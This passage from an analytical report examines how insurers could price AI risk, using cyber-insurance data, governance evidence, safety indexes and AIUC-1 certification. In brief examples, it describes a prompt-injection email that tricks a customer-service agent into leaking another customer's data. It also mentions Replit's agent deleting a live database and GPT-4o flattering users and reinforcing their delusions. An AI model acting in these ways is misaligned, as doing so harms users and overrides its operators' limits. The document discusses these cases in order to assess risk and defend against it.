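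A fairer test is whether the same insurers do well in different years. We can compare the NAIC's figures for 2024 with its figures for 2023 (NAIC, *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market*, 2024) and 2020 (NAIC, 2021).

| Insurer | Loss ratio 2020 | Loss ratio 2023 | Loss ratio 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartford | 25% | 11% | 12% |
| Beazley | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Berkshire Hathaway | 26% | 47% | 86% |
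| Liberty Mutual | 30% | 74% | 71% |
| AXA | 98% | 63% | 36% |

Only Hartford was among the best five in all three years. Berkshire Hathaway went from the best five in 2020 to the worst five in 2024, and AXA went from the worst five to the best. For the 14 insurers in the top 20 in all three years, the rank correlation between results is 0.39 between 2023 and 2024 but only 0.07 between 2020 and 2024. A correlation of 1 would mean their order never changed, and random changes would give a correlation of about 0. With only 14 insurers, even 0.39 could be due to chance. Lasting differences in skill may exist, but they explain much less than the gap between quarters suggests.

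Prices also affect the comparison, because the loss ratio divides claims by premiums. If an insurer raises its prices by a quarter and keeps the same customers, a loss ratio of 60% will fall to 48% with no improvement in anyone's security. Falling prices have the opposite effect. Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the market's loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, its second annual increase, during an eight-quarter run of price cuts.

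The insurers also sell different products. The average standalone cyber policy costs $2,287, while the average add-on to another business policy costs $151, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*. Some insurers' claims take years to settle, so their early figures can understate losses. Tokio Marine HCC (2025) estimates that the reported 2023 loss ratio of 35.5% for cyber cover sold within package policies could eventually exceed 50%. Starr reported a 2023 loss ratio of 0.0% on $260 million of premiums, which looks more like a reporting gap than a year without losses.

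The NAIC figures leave out companies that insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives, which do not report to the NAIC. Large companies with good security increasingly do this. The rating agency AM Best told Cybersecurity Dive that companies with strong security and few past losses prefer to keep the benefit of their own good record. An insurer would expect this kind of adverse selection if its prices did not reward good security enough.

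Trout and colleagues give one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on ranking insurers. In a survey of German businesses, cyber losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped their customers improve their security, but the companies that bought insurance may also have been more careful from the start.

### Fire, surgery and nuclear power

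Property insurers have had more success setting prices from observable attributes. The Insurance Services Office, which also drafted the AI exclusions, scores American communities' fire protection from 0 to 105.5 points, using a method developed from a schedule that fire insurers published in 1915. Assessors compare emergency communications, the fire department's equipment and training, and the water supply with published technical standards. A second schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to rate how well a community adopts and enforces building codes. Trout and colleagues, who want a similar schedule for AI agents, report that property insurers use these scores everywhere and charge less in communities with better fire protection.

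These attributes are easier to use than a security questionnaire for several reasons. An assessor can inspect a fire engine or measure the flow from a water main, and both will probably still be there next year. The physical link to losses is clear, since water puts out fires. A town can't easily fake a water supply, and the assessors score the town, while its homeowners and businesses buy most of the insurance. Fires are also common enough for insurers to check the scores against claims.

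As evidence that the schedules work, Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that adopting up-to-date building codes saves $11 for every dollar spent. The estimate supports the codes, but it does not measure how accurately the scores predict an insurer's claims. A score based on effective codes should still be somewhat related to claims.

After malpractice premiums for anesthesiologists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims files to find out what was going wrong. They developed recommended practices from the findings, and doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% lower premiums. Deaths from anesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage also fell, from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues call the project a major driver of the improvement,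 though drugs and equipment also changed over the same decades. Cyber insurers, by contrast, mostly kept their data to themselves until 2021, when several large ones set up a company to share it.

Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from, so their position was closer to an AI insurer's. Early on, they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the period estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that would mean one incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

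The insurers also set premiums that differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports on each plant. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the plants' operators founded an institute that inspects plants and pools data on incidents, and their mutual insurer gave discounts for good results. Serious incidents then became much rarer, but regulators also became stricter in the same period, so the inspections and discounts can't explain the whole decline. Accidents were also too rare to test whether a plant with a 40% lower premium was 40% safer. The insurers relied instead on engineers who understood how a reactor could fail and could inspect the plant in person.

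### How much of this carries over to AI

Many of the specific signals used in cyber insurance probably don't apply to AI risk. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give underwriters evidence about AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cyber control would plausibly have prevented the harm or made it much smaller. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that she found no applicable control for 329 incidents (92%) and a partly useful one for the other 28.

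Most cyber controls are meant to keep out intruders. Multi-factor authentication checks who is logging in, and device security looks for malicious activity. Neither would detect a chatbot inventing a refund policy or a legal citation, because the chatbot is doing its normal job with the permissions it was given. Harmful outputs were a small share of the incidents Kenneally studied but a disproportionate share of the most severe ones.

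The 92% depends on one person's judgments, and her company stands to gain if insurers decide they need new kinds of evidence. It also depends on what counts as a standard cyber control. For example, strict limits on permissions could have stopped Replit's AI agent from deleting a live database. Such limits could count as an old control, since security teams have long restricted staff accounts, or as a new one, since they apply to an AI agent. Earlier, *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) compared 11 cyber controls with 15 AI threats and estimated an average gap of about 78%. It also relied on expert judgment, and it recommended extending several old controls, including access management and logging, to AI systems.

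Kenneally's count also misses incidents that never reach public lists, since companies have reason to keep quiet about failures that outsiders can't see. When a hacker steals data through an AI tool, the victim may report an ordinary data breach. If many such cases are missing from the AI databases, cyber controls could prevent a larger share of AI losses than Kenneally's count suggests. Public databases also rarely record what an incident cost, as Trout and colleagues note, so 92% of incidents could account for a very different share of the money lost.

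The methods of cyber insurance carry over to AI better than its list of controls. An AI insurer can match its signals with claims, test whether they improve on predictions based on the applicant's size alone, and look for different signals for different kinds of loss. But it can't rely on outside scans, the most convenient part of cyber underwriting. Bitsight can check over the internet whether a company has fixed a known flaw. An outsider can talk to a company's public chatbot but can't see who approves an internal agent's actions or what the agent is allowed to delete, so the insurer needs the applicant's cooperation.

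## What can a company's governance and risk posture tell an underwriter?

A company's governance is the responsibilities, rules and records that cover who decides what its AI systems may do and what happens when one fails. An applicant that cooperates can show these to an underwriter. Its risk posture is the AI risks it accepts and the controls it operates against them in practice, which may differ from its written rules. For example, a bank's policy could require staff to review every loan its AI agent proposes, but staff might approve 400 an hour without reading them.

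As Kenneally told Hinton, no ordinary security control can establish that a decision an AI system was allowed to make is "accurate, appropriate or within authority". Someone at the company has to decide how far that authority goes and check that the system stays within it.

### What underwriters ask

Some insurers are considering policies whose cover and price depend on how well a company governs its AI, according to Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers writing for Slaughter and May. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an April 2026 guide from the insurer Chubb, advises corporate buyers to document who is responsible for AI, check their vendors and log the use of AI tools before they renew their policies. It also suggests that they ask underwriters what evidence of board-level governance would get them better terms, so buyers apparently can't assume they already know.

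Trout and colleagues give a longer list of questions. They suspect that some of the most useful are who manages AI risk, what that person has the power to do, and how well they have done so far. The power to switch a system off is probably the most important, because a faulty agent keeps making mistakes while managers work out who may stop it.

An underwriter can test the competence of a company's managers by asking them to explain a basic safeguard. Trout and colleagues suggest the "rule of two", under which an AI agent should have at most two of three risky abilities: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and either communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. A customer-service agent that reads incoming emails, looks up accounts and sends replies has all three, so an attacker could write an email that tricks it into sending out another customer's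 data. A manager can memorize the rule before the interview, so it is better to ask which of the company's own agents break it and why.

An inventory of AI systems is useful because a company can't control a system it doesn't know about. For example, staff may be pasting customer records into an unapproved public chatbot. Chubb recommends a list of permitted tools, with software that stops confidential data from leaving the company.

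Approval before release should reduce the frequency of losses, because tests can catch a fault before it affects customers. Version control, which keeps a record of every change to a system, should mostly reduce their severity, because staff can go back to the last version that worked if an update makes an agent worse. Going back is harder when the fault is in a model that an outside provider updates on its own schedule.

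Records of incidents and near misses (failures caught before they did harm) can reveal a weakness before it causes a large loss. They also help settle claims. Trout and colleagues point out that without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from how the customer set it up. The distinction matters if the policy covers only one of the two causes.

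Vendor contracts affect how much of a loss the insurer can recover. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take its customer's place in seeking compensation from whoever caused the loss, but it can recover only what the customer could have. So a cap on the vendor's liability, like the one in OpenAI's standard terms, normally limits the insurer too.

Governance can also affect the cost of a lawsuit. Chubb calls governance documents a "defence asset", because a company accused of negligence has to show that it took reasonable care. For example, if a chatbot becomes less accurate over time and customers lose money, the outcome may depend on whether the company monitored it reasonably. A good policy that staff ignored could weaken the company's defence, since the plaintiff can use it to show that the company knew what it should have done.

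All of these arguments are plausible, but nobody has published enough AI claims to test them.

### From a statement to an outcome

An underwriter can get four kinds of evidence on each of these questions. From weakest to strongest, they are a statement, such as a "yes" on an application form; a written policy; a record that staff followed the policy; and an observed outcome.

| Subject | Written policy | Record that staff followed it | Observed outcome |
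|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A named manager may stop any AI system | Minutes of decisions, including releases the manager delayed or refused | Time from a serious warning to a decision |
| Inventory | Staff must register every AI system | A register that matches software bills and network logs | Share of systems in use that the register omits |
| Approval before release | Every release needs tests and a sign-off | Test results and sign-offs dated before each release | Share of releases that led to an incident |
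| Version control and rollback | Staff must be able to reverse every change | Change logs and rollback drills | Time taken to restore a working version |
| Incidents and near misses | Staff must report both | Dated reports and the fixes that followed | Share of incidents that repeat an earlier one |
| Vendor contracts | Contracts must include notice of model changes | Signed contracts with that term | Share of model changes the vendor announced in advance |
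| Staff competence | Reviewers must complete training | Results of exercises | Share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch |

An underwriter should read a company's incident response plan for AI failures, not just ask on an application form whether one exists. Almost any company can answer "yes" to that question. A useful plan would identify who can switch off each agent at night, which logs to preserve and who contacts customers. Because a company can copy a plan from the internet, the underwriter should also check that it mentions the company's own agents and current employees.

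An underwriter could check whether a company uses its incident response plan by asking for the files on its last five incidents and its latest rehearsal. If the plan requires staff to switch off a faulty agent within an hour, each file should record who did so and when. Rehearsal files are especially informative at companies that have had few incidents.

The outcomes to measure are the time to detect a failure and the time to correct it. For a fault that does steady harm until someone fixes it, the loss is roughly

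harm per day × (days to detect + days to correct)

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day, and a bad update makes it overpay 3% of them by $50 each. That costs $3,000 a day. A company that notices after ten days and needs two more to fix the problem loses $36,000. One that notices after a day and restores the old version six hours later loses $3,750. The frequency of failure is the same at both companies, but the severity at the second is about a tenth as high.

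Response times may matter more for AI than for human error because, according to Chubb's guide, an AI system can repeat one mistake across thousands of transactions before anyone reacts. Fast detection is much less useful when a single action does all the damage. For example, when Replit's coding agent deleted its user's database, a quick response could only have shortened the recovery.

Companies can easily make these times look better than they are. If the clock starts with the first customer complaint, a company that never looks for faults will appear to detect them immediately. The clock should start at the first wrong output, which staff can often find afterwards in the logs. An average also omits every failure that nobody has noticed. To estimate how many failures go unnoticed, a tester can plant harmless faults and count how many the staff find. If they find 17 out of 20, the estimated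 detection rate is 85%, though with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%.

Outcomes are harder to fake than policies, but they are subject to luck. A company with no serious incidents in a year could still have a true rate of up to about three a year, at 95% confidence. With a log of 60 near misses, an underwriter can estimate the near-miss rate much more precisely, with a typical error of about 13%. That estimate helps predict claims only if near misses and losses have similar causes.

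If an insurer charges more for each near miss that a company reports, staff will stop reporting them. A short log of near misses may mean that the company's systems are safe or that it doesn't look for problems. Planting faults and checking whether staff find them can help show which is true. The insurer would do better to reward companies for finding and fixing faults than for having short logs.

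### Are records really harder to fake?

Governance documents may be a weak signal because a company can buy a policy template or have an AI model write one in minutes. Once most companies have a policy, having one no longer helps an underwriter tell them apart. Lloyd's Market Association's *AI adoption more than doubles across the Lloyd's market in 12 months* (2026), a survey of insurers' own use of AI with 39 responses, found that 93% were building governance frameworks. If applicants answered the same way, asking about frameworks could at best identify the other 7%.

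Underwriters may still benefit from asking whether a company has a policy document. A company that lacks even a document that is easy to produce may be one of the worst risks, much as the 4% of companies without hardening had far more cyber events in Marsh McLennan's data. But having the document can justify only a small discount.

Company records are much harder to forge when other parties can check them. An AI model can write a year of plausible meeting minutes, but a false incident log would have to agree with the cloud provider's access logs, the model provider's bills and customers' own copies of their complaints. An underwriter who picks five dates at random and asks for every record from those days will probably learn more than one who reads a binder the applicant prepared.

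The threat of losing cover gives applicants another reason to be honest, but it is unclear how strong that reason is. A lawyer interviewed for *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (Baker and Griffith, 2007) said that insurers find it difficult to cancel a policy over false statements. The lawyer cited failed attempts involving Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco and Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, who headed two companies at the center of accounting scandals.

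### What insurers learned from covering directors

Baker and Griffith studied directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which for public companies mainly covers lawsuits by shareholders. A listed American company had about a 2% chance each year of facing a shareholder class action. In 2005 the average settlement was over $24 million and the median was $7 million. Because suits were so rare, underwriters couldn't judge most applicants by their claims history, so they looked closely at how the companies were run.

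Between late 2004 and early 2006, Baker and Griffith interviewed 41 people in the business, including 21 underwriters from 14 companies. The underwriters started with a price based on the applicant's market value and, at most insurers, its industry. Many also used the volatility of its share price. They then adjusted the price for other attributes, including governance. One broker thought an underwriter's judgment could move the price by 40% in either direction.

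The underwriters considered formal features, such as whether the board was independent and whether the chief executive also chaired it, but they put more weight on what they called culture and character. Baker and Griffith took culture to mean the incentives and constraints that really operate inside a company, and character to mean how likely top managers are to put their own interests ahead of the company's.

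To judge culture, underwriters asked how bad news reached senior managers and whether staff followed the company's controls. One corporate insurance buyer said underwriters compared what a company told them with the evidence that it was "actually doing it". They also judged character in meetings. One underwriter asked a manufacturer's finance chief whether the company had ever polluted an aquifer. "It was a small aquifer," he replied, and argued that the amount of pollution was trivial. The underwriter concluded that he was a bad risk because he explained problems away instead of solving them. An AI underwriter could check for this habit by asking about the applicant's worst AI failure.

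These interviews are good evidence of what underwriters believed, but they don't show that companies with a better culture had fewer or cheaper lawsuits. Baker and Griffith had no data on losses and say they cannot evaluate whether underwriters measured culture and character well. They argue mainly that insurers, with a lot of money at stake, would not have spent time on these attributes unless they thought it worthwhile.

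Baker and Griffith's own interviews give reasons for caution. People who are good at deceiving investors are probably good at deceiving underwriters too. Underwriters had sales targets, and one broker said that a certain insurer offered very good deals on difficult companies when it was behind at the end of the month. Attention to governance rose after the collapse of Enron, but another broker said it was already fading as competition increased. Baker and Griffith found no sign that underwriters exaggerated the value of their judgment to protect their jobs, but could not rule it out.

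Their later work was less encouraging. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on their later book, reports that they found D&O insurers in practice neither match prices to each customer's risk nor monitor the managers they cover. According to Insurance Journal, a companion study in 2007 found that these insurers neither required nor provided loss-prevention measures. The underwriters may have tried to price governance but failed because competitors' prices limited what they could charge.

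Baker and Griffith quote one statistical result that links executive pay, an aspect of governance, to lawsuits. Each additional 1% of a chief executive's contract that consisted of medium- and long-term incentives was associated with a 0.3% rise in expected litigation and a $3.4 million rise in expected settlement costs. Executives with more to gain from a high share price may be more tempted to mislead investors, though companies that pay this way may also differ in other respects. Pay is much easier to measure than culture, so this result offers little support for the underwriters' impressions of people.

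A senior actuary told Baker and Griffith that experienced underwriters spent little time entering their ratings into the company's system and left it to assistants, so the entries did not always reflect what the underwriters thought. An insurer cannot use such records to find out whether its underwriters' judgments predicted claims. An AI insurer could have each underwriter score an applicant's governance on a fixed scale before setting the price, then compare the scores with claims a few years later.

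### Do underwriters overestimate their clients?

In a survey of Lloyd's underwriters, nearly half thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. But in a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues conclude from these results that there is "a significant disconnect".

The two figures are not directly comparable because the first is a share of underwriters, each giving an opinion about many clients, while the second is a share of businesses, each describing itself. Lloyd's clients may differ from the businesses Deloitte surveyed. The questions also differed, since "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and managing AI risk in general is easier than governing agents that act on their own.

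Suppose an underwriter has 100 clients, and 20 of them have mature governance of their agents. Another 50 use no agents, only a simple question-answering chatbot that they check properly. The underwriter could reasonably conclude that most clients manage their AI risk adequately, even though only one in five would report mature governance of agents. With different numbers, that conclusion would be badly wrong, and the underwriter can't tell from the surveys which case applies.

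A better reason to doubt the underwriters' confidence is that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI at all, according to the mid-2025 Lloyd's survey that CSIS quotes. That makes it hard to judge how well the customer manages it. The businesses' answers may also be unreliable, since each business was grading itself and "mature" has no fixed meaning. To measure the gap, a researcher would have to ask underwriters about particular clients, then have someone inspect those clients using the same criteria.

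### What safety scores say about AI developers

The leading model providers publish more about their governance than most companies that use their models. Several have safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine developers on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

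The index uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, preparation for existential risks, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents and news reports, and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains where they had expertise, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

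On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) scored below 0.9.

An insurer would choose slightly different indicators. The institute gives developers credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Both have little to do with whether a chatbot will defame someone. Still, the ranking hardly changes if we average only the letter grades for the risk assessment, current harms and governance domains. Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai, and xAI and DeepSeek tie.

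The quality of the evidence is a bigger problem. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. Most of its evidence therefore consists of statements and written policies.

The index also shows how far a company's policies can differ from its practice. Reviewers found that the treatment of whistleblowers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. OpenAI's safety framework provides for an advisory group, but the company's leadership can override the group's advice. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to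 pause development if their models became too dangerous. An insurer that had given a discount for such a pledge would have had to check every few months whether the pledge still applied.

The index does not test whether companies with higher grades go on to have fewer incidents. Comparing grades with past incidents would be circular, because this edition grades companies partly on their record of major incidents. A fair test would use only incidents after June 3, 2026, and adjust for how much people use each company's models. OpenAI has the second-highest score and faces a growing number of wrongful-death suits, but it also has far more users than Mistral, which came last. The test would also make companies that disclose their failures look worse than companies that hide them.

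Even a well-designed test would have little statistical power. With nine companies, the rank correlation between grades and incidents would have to be about 0.7 to rule out chance with confidence. Comparing several editions of the index would help a little, but the companies' scores change slowly, so each edition adds less information than nine new companies would.

The grades are also of limited use for assessing most applicants, who build on these developers' models or use them in their own business. Every company that runs an agent on an OpenAI model would have the same developer score, regardless of how well it governs that agent.

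## What does certification or an outside audit add?

Few underwriters have the time or skill to inspect every applicant's AI systems and the records behind them. A certificate lets them rely on a check an outsider has already done. How much they should rely on it depends mostly on what the outsider examined and what it stood to gain.

### Brakes and braking distance

Trout and colleagues compare checking whether a car has brakes with measuring whether it stops within a set distance. Similarly, an auditor can check whether an AI agent has safeguards against attacks, or count how many attacks succeed in a standard set of tests.

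ISO 42001 is closer to asking about the brakes. The International Organization for Standardization, which has no connection to the Insurance Services Office, published it in 2023. It covers a company's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which the company runs its AI. Sensiba, a firm that audits companies against ISO 42001, says the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how severely the agent fails when they don't. A bank could therefore hold the certificate and still run a bad agent. (Sensiba also audits against a rival standard that tests agents, so it gains if companies decide they need both.)

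Certifying a process has one advantage for an insurer. A test result describes one version of one agent, but a policy usually lasts a year, and the company may release several new versions in that time. A good release process will probably catch more of the faults in those versions.

The table compares ISO 42001 with three alternatives: the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency; STAR for AI from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit; and AIUC-1 from AIUC, which sells AI cover. Most of the entries come from Trout and colleagues. The audit intervals for ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 come from Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide published by the voice-agent company ElevenLabs. The interval for STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for auditors.

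| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How a company manages its AI | How an organization manages AI risks | Mainly the cybersecurity of systems built on language models | The security, safety and reliability of particular agents |
| Who checks | An accredited certification body | Nobody | An outside auditor | AIUC runs tests, and an auditor accredited by AIUC reviews the controls |
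| How often | Every year, in a three-year cycle | Never | At least every 12 months | Tests every quarter, audit every year |
| Revision of the standard | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |
| Test score required? | No, but the company must test | No, but NIST recommends testing | No, but the company must test | Yes |

This is the main published comparison of the four, and AIUC employs four of its authors, including the lead. They disclose the conflict in a footnote but give the number as three. They say they applied the same criteria to each standard, relied on the published texts and included AIUC-1's drawbacks, such as being more rigid and burdensome and changing often. Their co-authors from other organizations reviewed the comparison but take no position on AIUC-1's relative merits. Most of the table is easy to check, but the "yes" in its last row is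 harder to confirm.

### One risk under four standards

Suppose an airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, as Air Canada's did.

ISO 42001 does not mention invented answers. Its closest control, 6.2.4, requires a company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but gives no further guidance. An airline could probably satisfy an auditor with a careful test plan that contained no questions about refunds.

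NIST's supplement on generative AI calls invented answers "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce them. An airline can ignore these recommendations, and no auditor will check whether it follows them. STAR for AI has a general control for validating outputs, AIS-09. It covers invented answers and other invalid outputs but does not prescribe a remedy.

The July 15 release of AIUC-1, which AIUC reproduced in its July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, has three requirements on invented answers. D001 calls for safeguards such as fact-checking and citations. D002 calls for outside experts to test for invented answers at least every three months, and myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists this testing as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. E003 calls for a plan for invented answers that cost customers a lot of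 money, including who is responsible and how to inform those customers.

An airline that followed all three would have a better chance of catching the refund error, provided the testers asked about refunds. But D002 calls for qualified testers, a schedule, and records of the results and repairs, without setting a maximum error rate. Trout and colleagues say that certification depends on meeting benchmarks in standardized tests, so the pass marks must be set somewhere else, and an underwriter needs to see them. If a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year, a pass mark of one invented answer in 1,000 would allow 100 invented answers, and one in 50 would allow 2,000.

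Trout and colleagues expect US courts to judge reasonable care by NIST's framework, which nobody audits, rather than by ISO 42001, because courts have preferred free guidance from a government body in cybersecurity cases. A certificate will almost never settle a negligence case by itself, but the documents a company produces to get one can help its insurer defend the case. Certification might therefore make lawsuits cheaper even if it did nothing to prevent failures.

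### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

Certification takes most companies four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited as an auditor.

The first step is to decide which agents to assess. Companies with several usually start with the riskiest, such as those that have the most autonomy or access to the most sensitive data. But Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a vendor decides what counts as one and which to certify. A company with ten agents could certify only the safest and show the badge to its insurer. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

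AIUC then compares the company's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard. The July release has 51 requirements, and Limebear counts 130 controls under them, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Which ones apply depends on what the agent does, so a voice agent faces different requirements from one that writes code. AIUC's staff also help the company fill the gaps they find.

A certified company may still lack some sensible controls. In its filing, AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. Evidence that a company controls this risk would include a list of approved tools, transaction limits and a log of the agent's actions. Human approval is only a supplemental control, so an insurer that wants a person to approve every refund above $200 would have to ask about that separately.

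Once the company has filled the gaps, AIUC attacks its live system with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. It tries to make the agent invent answers, leak data, misuse its tools or follow malicious instructions hidden in what it reads. AIUC is therefore testing the repaired agent, which is the one an insurer would cover, but it has also helped the company prepare for the test. An underwriter would learn more from the share of attacks that succeeded than from the fact that the agent passed.

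Sensiba lists Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors, and has provisional accreditation itself. It says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI, the British standards organization, describes its own part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society.

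AIUC makes the final decision on whether to issue an AIUC-1 certificate. Limebear says the auditor decides, but AIUC's filing and Schellman (2026) both say that AIUC issues the certificate. In ISO certification, the certification body decides. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board uses to assess bodies that certify AI management systems, requires each body to keep authority over its own decisions to grant, refuse or suspend a certificate. AIUC-1's auditors answer to AIUC, which wrote the standard, while ISO certification bodies answer to an accreditor that did not write the standard they certify against.

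The certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so an underwriter should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

A company can change its agent a lot in three months. AIUC's filing lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model version, new tools, higher transaction limits and a larger customer base. An insurer could copy that list into its policy and require customers to report these changes when they happen.

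The standard also changes. Early in 2026, AIUC merged two requirements into others, so two certificates from the same year may cover different requirements. An insurer that wants to compare certificates with claims should record which release of the standard applied to each certificate.

### What is public about the ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs received the first prominent insurance policy based on an AIUC-1 certificate. The company reports that its voice agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It says the tests confirmed the agents' robustness but doesn't disclose how many the agents failed, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

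*AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (TBPN Digest, 2026) summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. It reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented answers, and that traditional insurers back it. ElevenLabs' announcement does not name those insurers or give the policy's limit, price or exclusions.

The announcement also leaves unclear whether the policy protects ElevenLabs, its customers or both. This matters because tests of the company's platform can't show that each business building on it has set up its agent safely. The platform runs more than three million agents, with uses ranging from customer support to sales. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate does not demonstrate that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

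ElevenLabs' customers can get their own certificates. The company says agents on its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. According to Limebear, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified a voice agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time configuring the tests.

If certification is this easy, more companies will get it, but a careless company can spend two hours on it as easily as a careful one. In Spence's terms, the certificate is then a credible signal only if careless companies' agents tend to fail the tests and need expensive repairs. Certificates that depend on the same platform's safeguards could also all prove wrong at once, which would add to an insurer's accumulation risk.

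### Who pays if the certificate is wrong?

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that paid them. The auditors have a similar problem, since each vendor chooses its own auditor and auditors compete for repeat business. ElevenLabs helps shape the standard's requirements for voice agents and holds a certificate for its own.

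AIUC's founders reply that certifying bad agents would cost them money. In the podcast interview *Underwriting Superintelligence* from The Cognitive Revolution, co-founder Rajiv Dattani argues that insurers don't want requirements so strict that nobody buys cover. They also don't want requirements so lax that customers can break their commitments, he says, because insurers pay for the resulting losses. The podcast's host disclosed an investment in AIUC. Kvist told Fortune (2025) more broadly that insurance is a third way between regulation, which is hard to get right, and voluntary promises by AI companies.

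This is a good argument about whoever bears the losses, but AIUC probably bears only a small part of any large loss. TBPN Digest reports that AIUC raised $15 million and works with existing insurers. One claim at AIUC's $50 million maximum would be more than three times the amount raised. AIUC's filing discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance but not its share of the losses.

Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 in certification fees and commission from a careless company, and the premium leaves the insurers $60,000 short of that company's expected losses. If AIUC bears a tenth of the shortfall, it still gains $24,000 by certifying the company. It loses money only if it bears more than half. Its partners might stop working with it after enough bad certificates, which is a real deterrent, but they may not see the pattern for years because claims arrive slowly.

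Property insurers avoided some of this conflict when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. They had good reason to want strict tests because they would have to pay for fire damage. The insurers behind AIUC's policies could protect themselves similarly by having another tester repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests.

That would also help with honest mistakes. AIUC warns in its filing that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". Since AIUC runs the technical tests for AIUC-1, a dangerous failure that its test scenarios don't cover could go unnoticed in every certified agent.

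### Checks on the companies that make the models

Trout and colleagues note that AIUC-1 has no controls for the model providers themselves. It only calls for certified companies to vet their providers. In its filing, AIUC suggests a second layer of checks, in which providers would disclose consistent information, announce changes to their models and take part in pooled assurance, where many customers could rely on the same outside review.

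Outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute already test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. But Trout and colleagues say that none of this work tracks failures that could hit many companies' agents at once, and an insurer needs that information to estimate its accumulation risk.

Such a failure can start with a deliberate change to a model. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many people found that the model flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Businesses that had built on the model could all have been exposed at once. An outside assessor with access to a developer's internal tests might be able to report whether the developer checks for such effects before releasing an update.

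The assessor would also need the right to publish. An insurer can't price a weakness that the developer has removed from the report, and a report published months late may come too late for the policy's renewal.

### Do certified systems have fewer claims?

No public data yet show that certification or outside audits help insurers underwrite AI risk. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for AIUC's policies or the other products they studied.

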